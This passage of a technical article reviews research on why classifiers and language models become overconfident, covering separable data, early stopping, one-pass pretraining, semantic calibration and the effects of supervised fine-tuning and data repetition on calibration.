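Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, study a simpler model in which the point where confidence becomes excessive has an exact formula. There are two equally common classes, and the inputs of each follow a normal distribution with the same spread but a different mean. For a linear classifier, two numbers then determine everything about calibration:

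- The confidence level is the standard deviation of the logit within a class.
- The expertise level is the distance between the two classes' average logits, divided by that standard deviation.

The classifier is calibrated when the two are equal. Doubling all the weights doubles the confidence level but leaves the expertise level alone, since the distance and the standard deviation both double. Accuracy depends only on expertise. For an expertise level of 2, the numbers are:

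| Confidence level | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 95.8% |

A classifier's expertise is highest when its weights point in the best direction, but its confidence level has no upper limit. A classifier that starts from zero weights is therefore underconfident at first, and becomes overconfident when its confidence level passes its expertise level. If the training data are separable and nothing restrains the weights, the classifier eventually becomes overconfident.

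Overconfidence can also arise when the data are not separable. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, analyze logistic regression with many more training examples (n) than parameters (d), on data generated by a logistic model. The loss now has a minimum at finite weights, and they assume that training reaches it. They prove that the resulting classifier is overconfident at every confidence above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The cause is again noise in the sample. Fitting this noise adds length to the estimated weights in directions that have no bearing on the true probability, which makes the logits larger without making them more informative.

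In simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence every time, and more of it with less data. They also found it in a linear classifier trained on 25,000 real images with 3,072 features each. But training does not always produce overconfidence. They constructed a different curve for turning scores into probabilities that makes the classifier slightly underconfident, though only for probabilities between 50% and 51%.

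Overconfidence can occur without a perfect fit, but a perfect fit removes the limit on it. If the model cannot separate its training data, overconfidence stops growing when training reaches the minimum loss, and ten times as much data should cut it to about a tenth. Neither holds when the model can separate the data.

### Image classifiers

Deep networks don't exactly meet any of these theorems' assumptions, but Guo and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence that they behave in a similar way. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 epochs (passes through the training data). Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, test loss rose again while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Further training thus improved the network's answers but made its probabilities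 worse, whereas in the simulation by Wu and colleagues it made both worse.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) examined which test examples caused the rising loss. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image dataset, for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when they first cut the learning rate, the test loss and the ECE both rose. The network's confidence was increasing for all its predictions, including the wrong ones, so the loss kept falling on correctly classified test images and the misclassified ones accounted for the whole increase in test loss.

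Much of the damage came from the scale of this network's logits. Raising the temperature to 2.5 lowered the test loss from 0.41 to 0.20. Rescaling could not have removed half of the loss if the later epochs had mainly taught the network wrong answers.

Mukhoti and colleagues' figures for larger sets of categories also show how close networks can come to the limit where calibration error equals test error. They measured calibration error using bins with equal numbers of answers.

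| Network and data | Test error | Calibration error | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 17.5% | 75% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 19.1% | 84% |
| Wide-ResNet-26-10, CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 15.3% | 74% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 24.5% | 21.0% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.8% | 15.2% | 31% |

On CIFAR-100, all four networks were most of the way to the limit. The network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 categories, made twice as many errors but was much further from the limit. A high error rate therefore doesn't lead to extreme overconfidence unless the logits also grow.

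Mukhoti and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 3, an example that the network already gets right with 90% probability contributes about 0.4% of its cross-entropy gradient, so it does little to push the logits higher. In the first row of the table, this change reduced the calibration error from 17.5% to 5.1%, and the test error fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.8%. On CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights at first had a larger norm under focal loss than under cross-entropy. Their norm became the smaller of the two between epochs 150 and 250, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

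### The gap between training and test calibration

A network usually stays calibrated on its own training data. Carrell and colleagues tracked a small vision transformer as it learned to distinguish cars from trucks by seeing each of 10,000 synthetic images 100 times. After 608 batches, its test error was still above 20%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both training and test images. Training and test ECE diverged soon after batch 1,000. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were both close to zero. Test error had also fallen, but test ECE had risen almost to the same level as test error.

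Carrell and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a million images that it saw only once, so it couldn't memorize them. Its test ECE stayed low throughout. Across several other architectures, test ECE never exceeded training ECE by more than test error exceeded training error. Since training ECE was nearly always small, this suggests a rule of thumb that a network's test ECE is at most about as large as the gap between its test and training error. They observed this in common settings and say that it isn't universally true. The rule gives only an upper limit, so a network with a large error gap can still be well calibrated if training stops before its confidence grows.

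Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, derive a link between ECE and the logit margin m. For K options and any set of examples,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−m)

The derivation has three steps. First, ECE is at most the average distance between an answer's confidence and its correctness, counted as 1 or 0, because averaging within bins can only cancel errors. Second, that distance is at most 1 minus the probability of the correct option. Third, the softmax keeps 1 minus that probability at or below (K − 1) × e^(−m).

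If the model gets every example right, the ECE is also at least the average of e^(−m) divided by K, so the margins of the training examples determine the training ECE up to a constant factor. With ten options and a margin of 10 on every example, the training ECE is at most 0.0004.

Test data are different because the model gets some examples wrong, and a wrong answer has a negative margin. One test example with a margin of −10 contributes a term of e^10, or about 22,000, to the average. Even if only one example in a thousand is like this, the bound on ECE is about 200, which is useless because ECE can't exceed 1. The bound explains why training ECE vanishes as the margins grow, but for test ECE it shows only that confident mistakes remove the guarantee.

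Morosini and colleagues tracked training and test ECE in a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Training ECE started low, rose, and then fell as the network fit its data. It moved together with the sharpness of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Test ECE also followed sharpness under plain gradient descent, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was only 0.15 under AdamW and −0.10 under Muon, the newer optimizer. Muon produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE close to zero, but its test ECE remained high. The researchers describe this as severe overconfidence.

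That description rests on the small network. They also trained a 20-layer convolutional network on the full dataset, with these results:

| Optimizer | Training ECE | Test ECE | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (gradient descent on small batches) | 0.000 | 0.081 | 75.2% |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 0.061 | 80.7% |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.065 | 80.3% |
| SAM | 0.006 | 0.020 | 85.0% |

Muon's test ECE is about the same as AdamW's and lower than SGD's. SAM, an optimizer that looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much, has the lowest. The test figures come from the step with the best validation result, so they exclude any later growth in confidence. This may be why the ECEs are so far below the error rates, unlike the ECEs in Mukhoti and colleagues' results.

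Large training margins are less of a problem if they carry over to new images. Morosini and colleagues suspected that a tiny change to a training image could wipe out Muon's margins. They added two penalties to the loss, one for predictions that change when the image changes slightly and one for a steep margin. Muon's test ECE dropped from 0.065 to 0.019 and its accuracy rose to 81.7%. The gain was smaller for the other optimizers. All these experiments used small images, so it is too early to generalize to large models.

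### The best time to stop depends on the goal

Since confidence outgrows accuracy late in training, stopping sooner can improve calibration, but in deep networks it also increases error. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest ECE on validation data. This improved the cross-entropy network's test ECE, but its test error was significantly higher than at later epochs. Choosing the epoch with the best accuracy instead gives lower test error but higher ECE.

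Many engineers pick the epoch with the lowest validation loss instead. Berta and colleagues show that this is a compromise between two goals, because the expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after replacing each of the model's outputs with the true probability for cases that get that output. It measures how well the model tells the classes apart, however badly it scales its confidence. They estimate it for a neural network by dividing the logits by the temperature that gives the lowest validation loss and taking the loss that remains. In the noisy-label example at 99% confidence, this method splits the test loss of 1.48 into 0.63 for refinement and 0.85 for calibration.

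The two errors reach their minimum at different times. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the calibration error was lowest early on, while the refinement error kept falling for longer. The validation loss was lowest in between, when neither error was at its minimum. They attribute this to a growth in confidence that starts once the network separates its training data, even while it is still learning to tell new images apart.

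Calibration can also peak after refinement. Berta and colleagues analyzed logistic regression with an L2 penalty, using the strength of the penalty in place of training time, so that a stronger penalty corresponds to stopping earlier. When most features are about equally informative, calibration is best at a stronger penalty than refinement is, which matches what they saw in image classifiers. When a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, as they think may happen in genomics, refinement is best at the stronger penalty and calibration improves as the penalty weakens. Training past that point would make the probabilities more trustworthy but the ranking of cases worse.

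They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest estimated refinement error and correcting the confidence afterwards. In their analysis of logistic regression, this lowered the final loss by up to 25% compared with stopping at the lowest loss, though by only 2% in a typical example. It also lowered test loss for two image networks on three datasets, and on most of the larger datasets among 196 tabular ones. Results were noisier on small datasets, where the choice of epoch can overfit the validation set. An epoch chosen this way may be more overconfident than the one with the lowest validation loss, so the method is safe only if the correction is made before anyone sets a confidence threshold.

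## Does longer pretraining make language models overconfident?

Longer pretraining mostly does not make language models overconfident, as long as they see varied text only once. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their image networks on the same images 350 times, but a language model usually sees most of its pretraining text a single time. Each batch is new to the model, so the loss on it is also a test loss. Memorizing how one passage continues does not help the model predict the next passage, and larger logits lower the loss only if the added confidence is justified on text the model has not seen. Carrell and colleagues' image network also stayed well calibrated when it saw each image only once.

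Longer pretraining makes a model more confident, but its loss on new text also falls. The evidence suggests that the rise in confidence is about as large as the fall in loss justifies. One way to check is to compare the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions.

### Entropy and loss

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all options)

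The entropy of a model's predictions is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. For probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the entropy is 0.83. If a model's loss is higher than its entropy, the model is overconfident.

The gap between the two turns out to be the scale derivative. Let log Z be the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over all options. The log-probability of an option is its logit minus log Z, so

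loss = log Z − z_true

entropy = log Z − mean logit

loss − entropy = mean logit − z_true

The right side of the last line is the derivative of the loss when all the logits grow by a common factor. If a small change in scale would neither raise nor lower the average loss, this derivative averages zero, and average entropy equals average loss. Take the ten examples with logits 2, 1 and 0, where A is correct for nine and B for one:

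| Scale s | Confidence in A | Average entropy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 | 91% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

A is right 90% of the time, so the model is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the last.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove this equality for any model that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, once training has brought the gradient to zero. Their paper is mainly about distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, but they treat pretraining as imitation of whatever process produced the text. Pretraining runs usually stop before the gradient reaches zero, so they also tested whether the equality holds in practice. They used two open families of language models, OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters), measured at the end of each of two pretraining stages,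 and Pythia (eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters). On about two million tokens of training text per saved copy of a model, entropy matched loss closely in both families. Larger models had both lower loss and lower entropy.

The equality also applies when a model cannot fit the text. The model's average entropy is then the entropy of the text plus the extra loss from the poor fit, so whatever the model fails to learn makes it less certain. Suppose a model cannot tell two equally common contexts apart, and the next word is always "the" after the first but only half the time after the second. The best the model can do is give "the" a probability of 75% in both. Its entropy is then 0.56 nats, compared with an average of 0.35 for the text. The model is underconfident after the first context and overconfident after the second, but its confidence is correct on average across the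 two.

Average entropy can also equal average loss in a badly calibrated model, because its errors can cancel. For example, a model choosing between two tokens might have 90% confidence and be right 80% of the time in half of the contexts, and have 75% confidence and be right 95% of the time in the other half. Its average entropy and average loss are both 0.444, yet its ECE is 0.15. Equality therefore rules out a model whose logits are too large or too small overall, but not one that is overconfident on hard text and underconfident on easy text.

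A second weakness is that Zucchet and Linderman measured loss and entropy on training text. A model that had memorized this text would have a loss and an entropy close to zero on it, so the two would nearly match even if the model were very overconfident on new text. This is less of a worry for Pythia, which went through its training text only once. In the pretrained OLMo 2 models, loss also equaled entropy on the examples later used for supervised fine-tuning, where the theory does not guarantee it. After fine-tuning, the equality still held on those examples but no longer on the pretraining text.

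Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested this more directly on held-out text in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They took 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families and adjusted their probabilities after training to improve calibration, which lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. By contrast, dividing the logits of Mukhoti and colleagues' overconfident image network by 2.5 halved its test loss. If pretraining had inflated the language models' logits in the same way, the adjustment should have lowered their loss far more.

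Even a perfectly calibrated language model may have learned very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language.

### One context, several continuations

The maximum-margin theorem assumes that every training example has one right label, but the same opening text can continue in several ways. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) works out what gradient descent does in this case. The model it studies represents each context by a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and training changes only the matrix that turns embeddings into logits.

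Suppose that the words "She is excellent at her role as a" appear ten times in the training text, seven times before "doctor" and three times before "lawyer". The lowest possible training loss comes from giving these words 70% and 30%. That fixes the difference between their logits:

z_doctor − z_lawyer = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

With more training, the difference approaches 0.85 and stays there. Words that never followed this context, such as "run", should get a probability of exactly zero, but no finite logits can produce that, so gradient descent keeps lowering their logits relative to the other two.

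Thrampoulidis proves this under two conditions. First, a single weight matrix must be able to produce the right logit differences among the seen continuations of every context. Second, there must be a matrix that gives all seen continuations of a context the same logit, at least 1 higher than that of any unseen continuation. Both conditions hold if the context embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. The loss then approaches its lower bound, the entropy of the recorded continuations. No finite weights reach that bound, so the weights grow without limit. Part of the weight matrix settles at a finite value, and the rest grows in the direction that separates seen from unseen continuations by the largest margin.

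A context that appears only once in the training data has only one seen continuation. There are no logit differences between seen continuations to settle, so training pushes the probability of that one towards 100%, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. Most long contexts in a large body of text are like this, because a passage of several hundred words seldom occurs twice in the same form. Even when a context appears ten times, a word that would follow it once in a thousand times has probably not been seen after it, so training pushes that word's probability towards zero, as it does for impossible words.

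The theory predicts severe overconfidence if a language model can fit every context separately and trains for long enough. Neither condition holds in one-pass pretraining. A corpus of trillions of tokens has vastly more contexts than an embedding has dimensions. Deep networks also train their embeddings, so they can fit more contexts than this comparison suggests, but still not all of them. The model therefore has to treat similar contexts alike. The continuations of "He is very good at his job as a" then inform the same prediction as those of similar contexts, and the probabilities settle near the frequencies in the whole group. One-pass training also doesn't return to a passage, so it can't keep raising the probability of the recorded continuation.

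Very large logit gaps are justified, however, for fixed phrases that have only one continuation, like the "example.org" in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Why whole answers can be calibrated too

Someone who asks a model a question cares about the answer as a whole, but pretraining has no term that rewards accurate confidence in an answer's meaning, or semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this confidence may be calibrated anyway, because miscalibration would mean that an easy change to the model could still lower the loss.

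Suppose that a model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Now lower the probability of every wording of its top answer by the same factor, and raise all the other answers to compensate, until semantic confidence is 60%. The expected loss per answer falls by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, can lower its loss. The proof holds for any way of grouping answers.

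The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is a much weaker assumption than that pretraining finds the best possible model. Nobody has proved it for language models, though Nakkiran and colleagues point to an earlier proof of an even weaker claim about neural networks.

What makes an adjustment easy to learn? A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot simply turn down an answer. To multiply the odds of its top answer by c (0.64 in the example), it has to multiply the probability of each candidate token by an amount proportional to

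1 + (c − 1) × g

where g is the probability that the finished answer will be the top one if this token comes next. The model therefore needs some estimate of g from the first token onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit on top of the model is enough to make the adjustment. For "What is the capital of France?", a model can easily estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris before it has chosen any words. For a long calculation, it usually can't.

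### Three predictions and 650 tests

The argument leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should have calibrated semantic confidence. Training with rewards or preferences can make models miscalibrated, because the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss. Reasoning step by step can make even a base model miscalibrated, because the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning starts. The last two predictions are only that calibration isn't guaranteed, so a well-calibrated result would not contradict them.

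Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

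| Model | Style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident on math |
| Trained further to follow instructions | Word or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Trained further to follow instructions | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The first row held for nearly every base model, including those with under a billion parameters. Models that answered in full sentences were about as well calibrated as those that answered in one word. This fits the theory, which requires only the meaning of the answer to be predictable.

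The models in the lower two rows had gone through various kinds of further training, so they don't show which kind caused the miscalibration. To find out, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one given supervised fine-tuning on instructions and the other given the same fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The distinction between proper and improper losses would suggest this result, though the comparison covers only one model family.

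They also checked the proposed mechanism. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged) to predict the distribution of the model's final answers, right or wrong, from the question alone. The model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for step-by-step reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The researchers could therefore tell which settings would be miscalibrated without looking at the correct answers.

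### Why reasoning can lead to underconfidence

If a model can't predict its final answer, the theory doesn't predict whether its confidence will be too high or too low. In base models on GSM8K, confidence was too low, partly because the scoring counts only whether the most common sampled answer is right.

Suppose that on every question, 30 of the 50 lines of reasoning reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The most common answer is then always correct, so accuracy is 100%, but semantic confidence is 60%, which gives an ECE of 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the most common answer was almost always correct but far from unanimous.

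For a system that takes a vote among samples, this is real underconfidence, and a 95% threshold would send people many answers that need no checking. But a system that samples one line of reasoning and returns its answer would be right 60% of the time in the example, so a confidence of 60% would be perfectly calibrated.

### Image classifiers and the limits of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast between language models and image classifiers to how people train them. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate, and often keep training while the test loss gets worse, as Guo and colleagues did. On this account, overconfidence depends on whether training continues past the point where larger logits help with new cases, not on whether the data are images or text.

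The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model learns how often people write each answer, and on such questions a popular answer is often false, so a model that matched the text perfectly could still be confidently wrong.

Their evaluations also compare different finished models rather than one model at different points in training. They used accuracy as a stand-in for the amount of training and model size. Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were neither better nor worse calibrated. This is consistent with longer pretraining having no effect on calibration, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training time from that of other differences between models.

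### Checkpoints of the same model

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed one model through pretraining. They used Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, from step 256 to the final step, 143,000, roughly doubling the number of steps each time. At every checkpoint they measured the next-token probability on three tasks:

- On ordinary text from the Pile, the collection that Pythia trained on, ECE dropped very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising.
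- On the first token of names in Wikipedia text, a test of factual knowledge, training had a stronger effect, and calibration improved along with accuracy.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy barely rose above chance. ECE fell for most of training but went up at the last checkpoint.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rise in ECE on MMLU may be a sign of overfitting, but they call this only a hypothesis because Pythia has no later checkpoints. The rise is weak evidence for inflated confidence. MMLU questions have four options, and if a model is right about 25% of the time whatever its confidence, its ECE mostly measures how far its confidence is above 25%. ECE can then change even if the model's knowledge doesn't. Overfitting to the pretraining text should also have raised ECE on that text, but it stayed low there.

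They found the same pattern across model sizes. All eight Pythia models had an ECE below 0.1 on ordinary text, with little difference between the smallest and the largest. On MMLU, the larger models were no more accurate than the smaller ones but less confident, so they were better calibrated.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which models learned artificial languages generated by fixed grammars. Their ECE on test data fell over the course of pretraining, whether or not the training text came with labels describing its source. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints of newer models, OLMo 3 and Marin, but addresses a different question, which is whether a method of estimating confidence that works at one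 checkpoint still works at later ones.

Zhu and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B, another base model, to follow instructions, and here longer training did harm calibration. They ran three passes of supervised fine-tuning on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. In almost every setting, ECE got worse with each pass. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's more uniform content. Calibration deteriorated much less when they trained only a LoRA adapter, with ECE often changing by about 0.001 per pass. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than it was before fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned to follow the format, but later passes reversed this.

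Finally, they applied RLHF to the model that had trained on Alpaca. Three passes of it made calibration no worse.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning did little harm to Mistral's calibration and DPO did a lot. Zhu and colleagues measured next-token confidence rather than semantic confidence, and they used RLHF rather than DPO. Their RLHF changed only a LoRA adapter, and it started from a model whose calibration fine-tuning had already worsened, so there was less left to damage. During fine-tuning, the cross-entropy loss protects calibration only while it keeps falling on new text, and three passes over a small, uniform dataset can easily go beyond that point.

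### When the text repeats

The argument for calibration in pretraining depends heavily on fresh text, but good text is limited, and a developer may train on some of it several times. Suppose a model sees ten different passages that open with "She is excellent at her role as a", of which seven continue with "doctor" and three with "lawyer". In Thrampoulidis's analysis, the model learns to give "doctor" a probability of 70%. If it instead sees one of the "doctor" passages ten times, that probability keeps rising towards 100%. A model with enough capacity should therefore become overconfident on new text if its training repeats a small corpus for long enough.

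Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, comes close to testing this. He trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. He repeated the run with five random seeds and measured calibration both on held-out Wikipedia text and on news stories. An automatic method divided each run into three phases, according to how the model's confidence changed:

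| Steps | Average entropy | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–1,500 | 1.354 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| 1,550–2,900 | 1.302 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| 2,950–3,000 | 1.296 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

Confidence rose and calibration got worse in all five runs, even though the loss was still improving. Durai concludes that developers should avoid checkpoints from the middle phase. But on Wikipedia text the ECE rose by less than 0.001, which would hardly matter when setting a confidence threshold. The increase on news was larger, at 0.007, but news also differs from the training data, so repetition may not be the cause. The paper doesn't give the number of passes through the data, so the result can't show how much repetition a model tolerates.

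A better experiment would copy the one Carrell and colleagues ran on images. Researchers would train the same language model for the same number of steps, once on fresh text and once on a small repeated corpus, and compare entropy with loss on held-out text. If the theory is right, entropy and loss should stay close in the first run, and the loss should rise above the entropy in the second.

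## What does supervised fine-tuning do to confidence?

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers of language models often repeat small datasets. A run may go through a few hundred or a few thousand example answers several times. SFT uses the same proper loss as pretraining, so the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers it too, but the protection against overconfidence lasts only while the loss keeps falling on new questions.

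Suppose that a model's best guess is right on 60% of the fine-tuning questions before it has seen their answers. If all other answers count as one option, its average loss is:

| Stage of training | Loss at 60% confidence | Loss at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, 60% of guesses right | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Later pass, all answers memorized | 0.51 | 0.05 |

During the first pass every question is new, so the loss penalizes unjustified confidence. Once the model has memorized the answers, higher confidence always lowers the loss, so, as in the separable case, nothing in the loss stops the logits from growing. On new questions, the model's guesses may still be right only 60% of the time.

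Fine-tuning data usually give one answer to each question, in one wording, even for math problems with several valid solutions. Training then pushes the probability of that wording towards 100%, as in Thrampoulidis's analysis of contexts with a single continuation. The example answers also rarely express doubt, so a model trained to imitate them learns to sound certain even on questions it can't answer reliably.

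### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, two small language models of the time, on classification tasks. While accuracy was still improving, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose or fell depending on whether confidence or accuracy was rising faster. Once accuracy leveled off, confidence kept rising, so the ECE rose too.

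One of the tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning on MNLI, T5 had these results on its test questions and on two harder sets of the same kind:

| Test set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 86.4% |

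On ANLI, the model was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such models don't learn to become calibrated in training, partly because their confidence in wrong answers rose throughout. ECE also grew after accuracy leveled off, which is better evidence of overconfidence. The rise in confidence alone is weak evidence, because a model that stays calibrated can also become more confident in its wrong answers, for example when its confidence and accuracy both go from 70% to 90%.

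Larger and newer models behave similarly. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for ten epochs on 300 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and tracked perplexity on the remaining questions. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so 1 divided by perplexity is the typical probability the model assigns to each token in the reference solution.

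| Epoch | Perplexity | Typical token probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 21% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 22% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 13% | 22.3% |
| 6 | 14.8 | 7% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 30.1 | 3% | 23.0% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 2% | 25.0% |

After epoch 2, accuracy hardly changed, but the loss more than doubled, from 1.5 to 3.7. Guo and colleagues' image classifier also showed rising test loss with steady or improving accuracy. But the perplexity here covers a whole worked solution, so it also rises if the model assigns high probability to a different route to the right answer. This measure alone therefore can't establish that the models are overconfident about their final answers, although Ruan and colleagues call the models overconfident.

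On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a model from epoch 3 and one from epoch 10 were about equally accurate with one answer per question (75.6% and 76.4%). With three or more samples per question, the epoch-10 model was less likely to produce at least one correct answer, because its samples were more alike. It also did worse when a second model picked the best sample, and raising the temperature, even to 2, didn't close that gap. Larger logits are therefore probably not the only cause. Semantic confidence measures agreement among samples, so it would presumably rise in such a model whether or not the answers improved.

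The learning rate affects how soon this happens. At a tenfold lower rate, test perplexity on math problems took about 20 epochs to rise as high as it had in ten at the higher rate. It also rose earlier with full fine-tuning than with LoRA and similar methods. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, but no number of epochs is safe at every learning rate.

### Why developers repeat the data anyway

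Repeating training examples can make a model much more accurate. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on either 400 long worked solutions for 128 epochs or 51,200 for one epoch, so both runs processed the same number of examples. The model trained on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition math and GPQA.

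They advise adding epochs until the model predicts the training tokens almost perfectly, since further epochs bring no gain. At about that point, the training data also become separable and the logits can start to grow without limit. Anyone who follows this advice should check calibration when they stop training, because accuracy on the training tokens doesn't measure overconfidence.

Choosing an earlier epoch can lower accuracy, as it did for image classifiers. In one of Ruan and colleagues' runs on math problems, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 model scored 1.3 points higher than the epoch 2 model on familiar kinds of problems but 2.7 points lower on unfamiliar ones.

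A different loss can reduce this conflict. Ruan and colleagues applied the focal loss from the image experiments to each token, with γ = 1, so tokens that the model has already learned contribute little to the loss. At epoch 10, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary SFT, while accuracy was the same on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on unfamiliar problems.

Label smoothing is another option. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that open models were significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning, and that label smoothing during SFT could preserve their calibration. It worked much less well in some settings, which the paper links to the models' hidden size (the length of their internal representations) and vocabulary size.

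Lower confidence doesn't by itself help separate right answers from wrong ones. In Chen and colleagues' MNLI experiment, label smoothing cut T5's ECE from 0.084 to 0.034. Average confidence fell from 84% to 77% for wrong answers and from 97% to 87% for right ones.

### Does fine-tuning spoil the ranking of answers?

A confidence threshold can still be useful after the scale of confidence has changed, if better answers still rank higher. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests this on 216 combinations of 12 confidence scores, six models and three tasks (English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and math). The models range from BART, a small, older model, to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

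Its measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, the researchers discard the lowest-scoring answers first and track the average quality of the rest. A PRR of 1 means the score orders the answers perfectly by quality, 0 is no better than random, and negative values are worse than random. After SFT, the PRR was lower in 112 combinations and higher in 104. The decrease was significant in 43 combinations and the increase in 47. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes the ranking substantially and unpredictably.

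The even split is misleading, though. Some of the 12 scores, such as average token probability, rise with confidence, while others, such as entropy, rise with doubt. The researchers didn't flip the sign of the second kind. For BART on translation, fine-tuning raised the PRR of token probability by 0.209 and lowered that of entropy by 0.208, so the same improvement was counted as both a gain and a loss. Pairs like this would produce a fairly even split whatever fine-tuning did.

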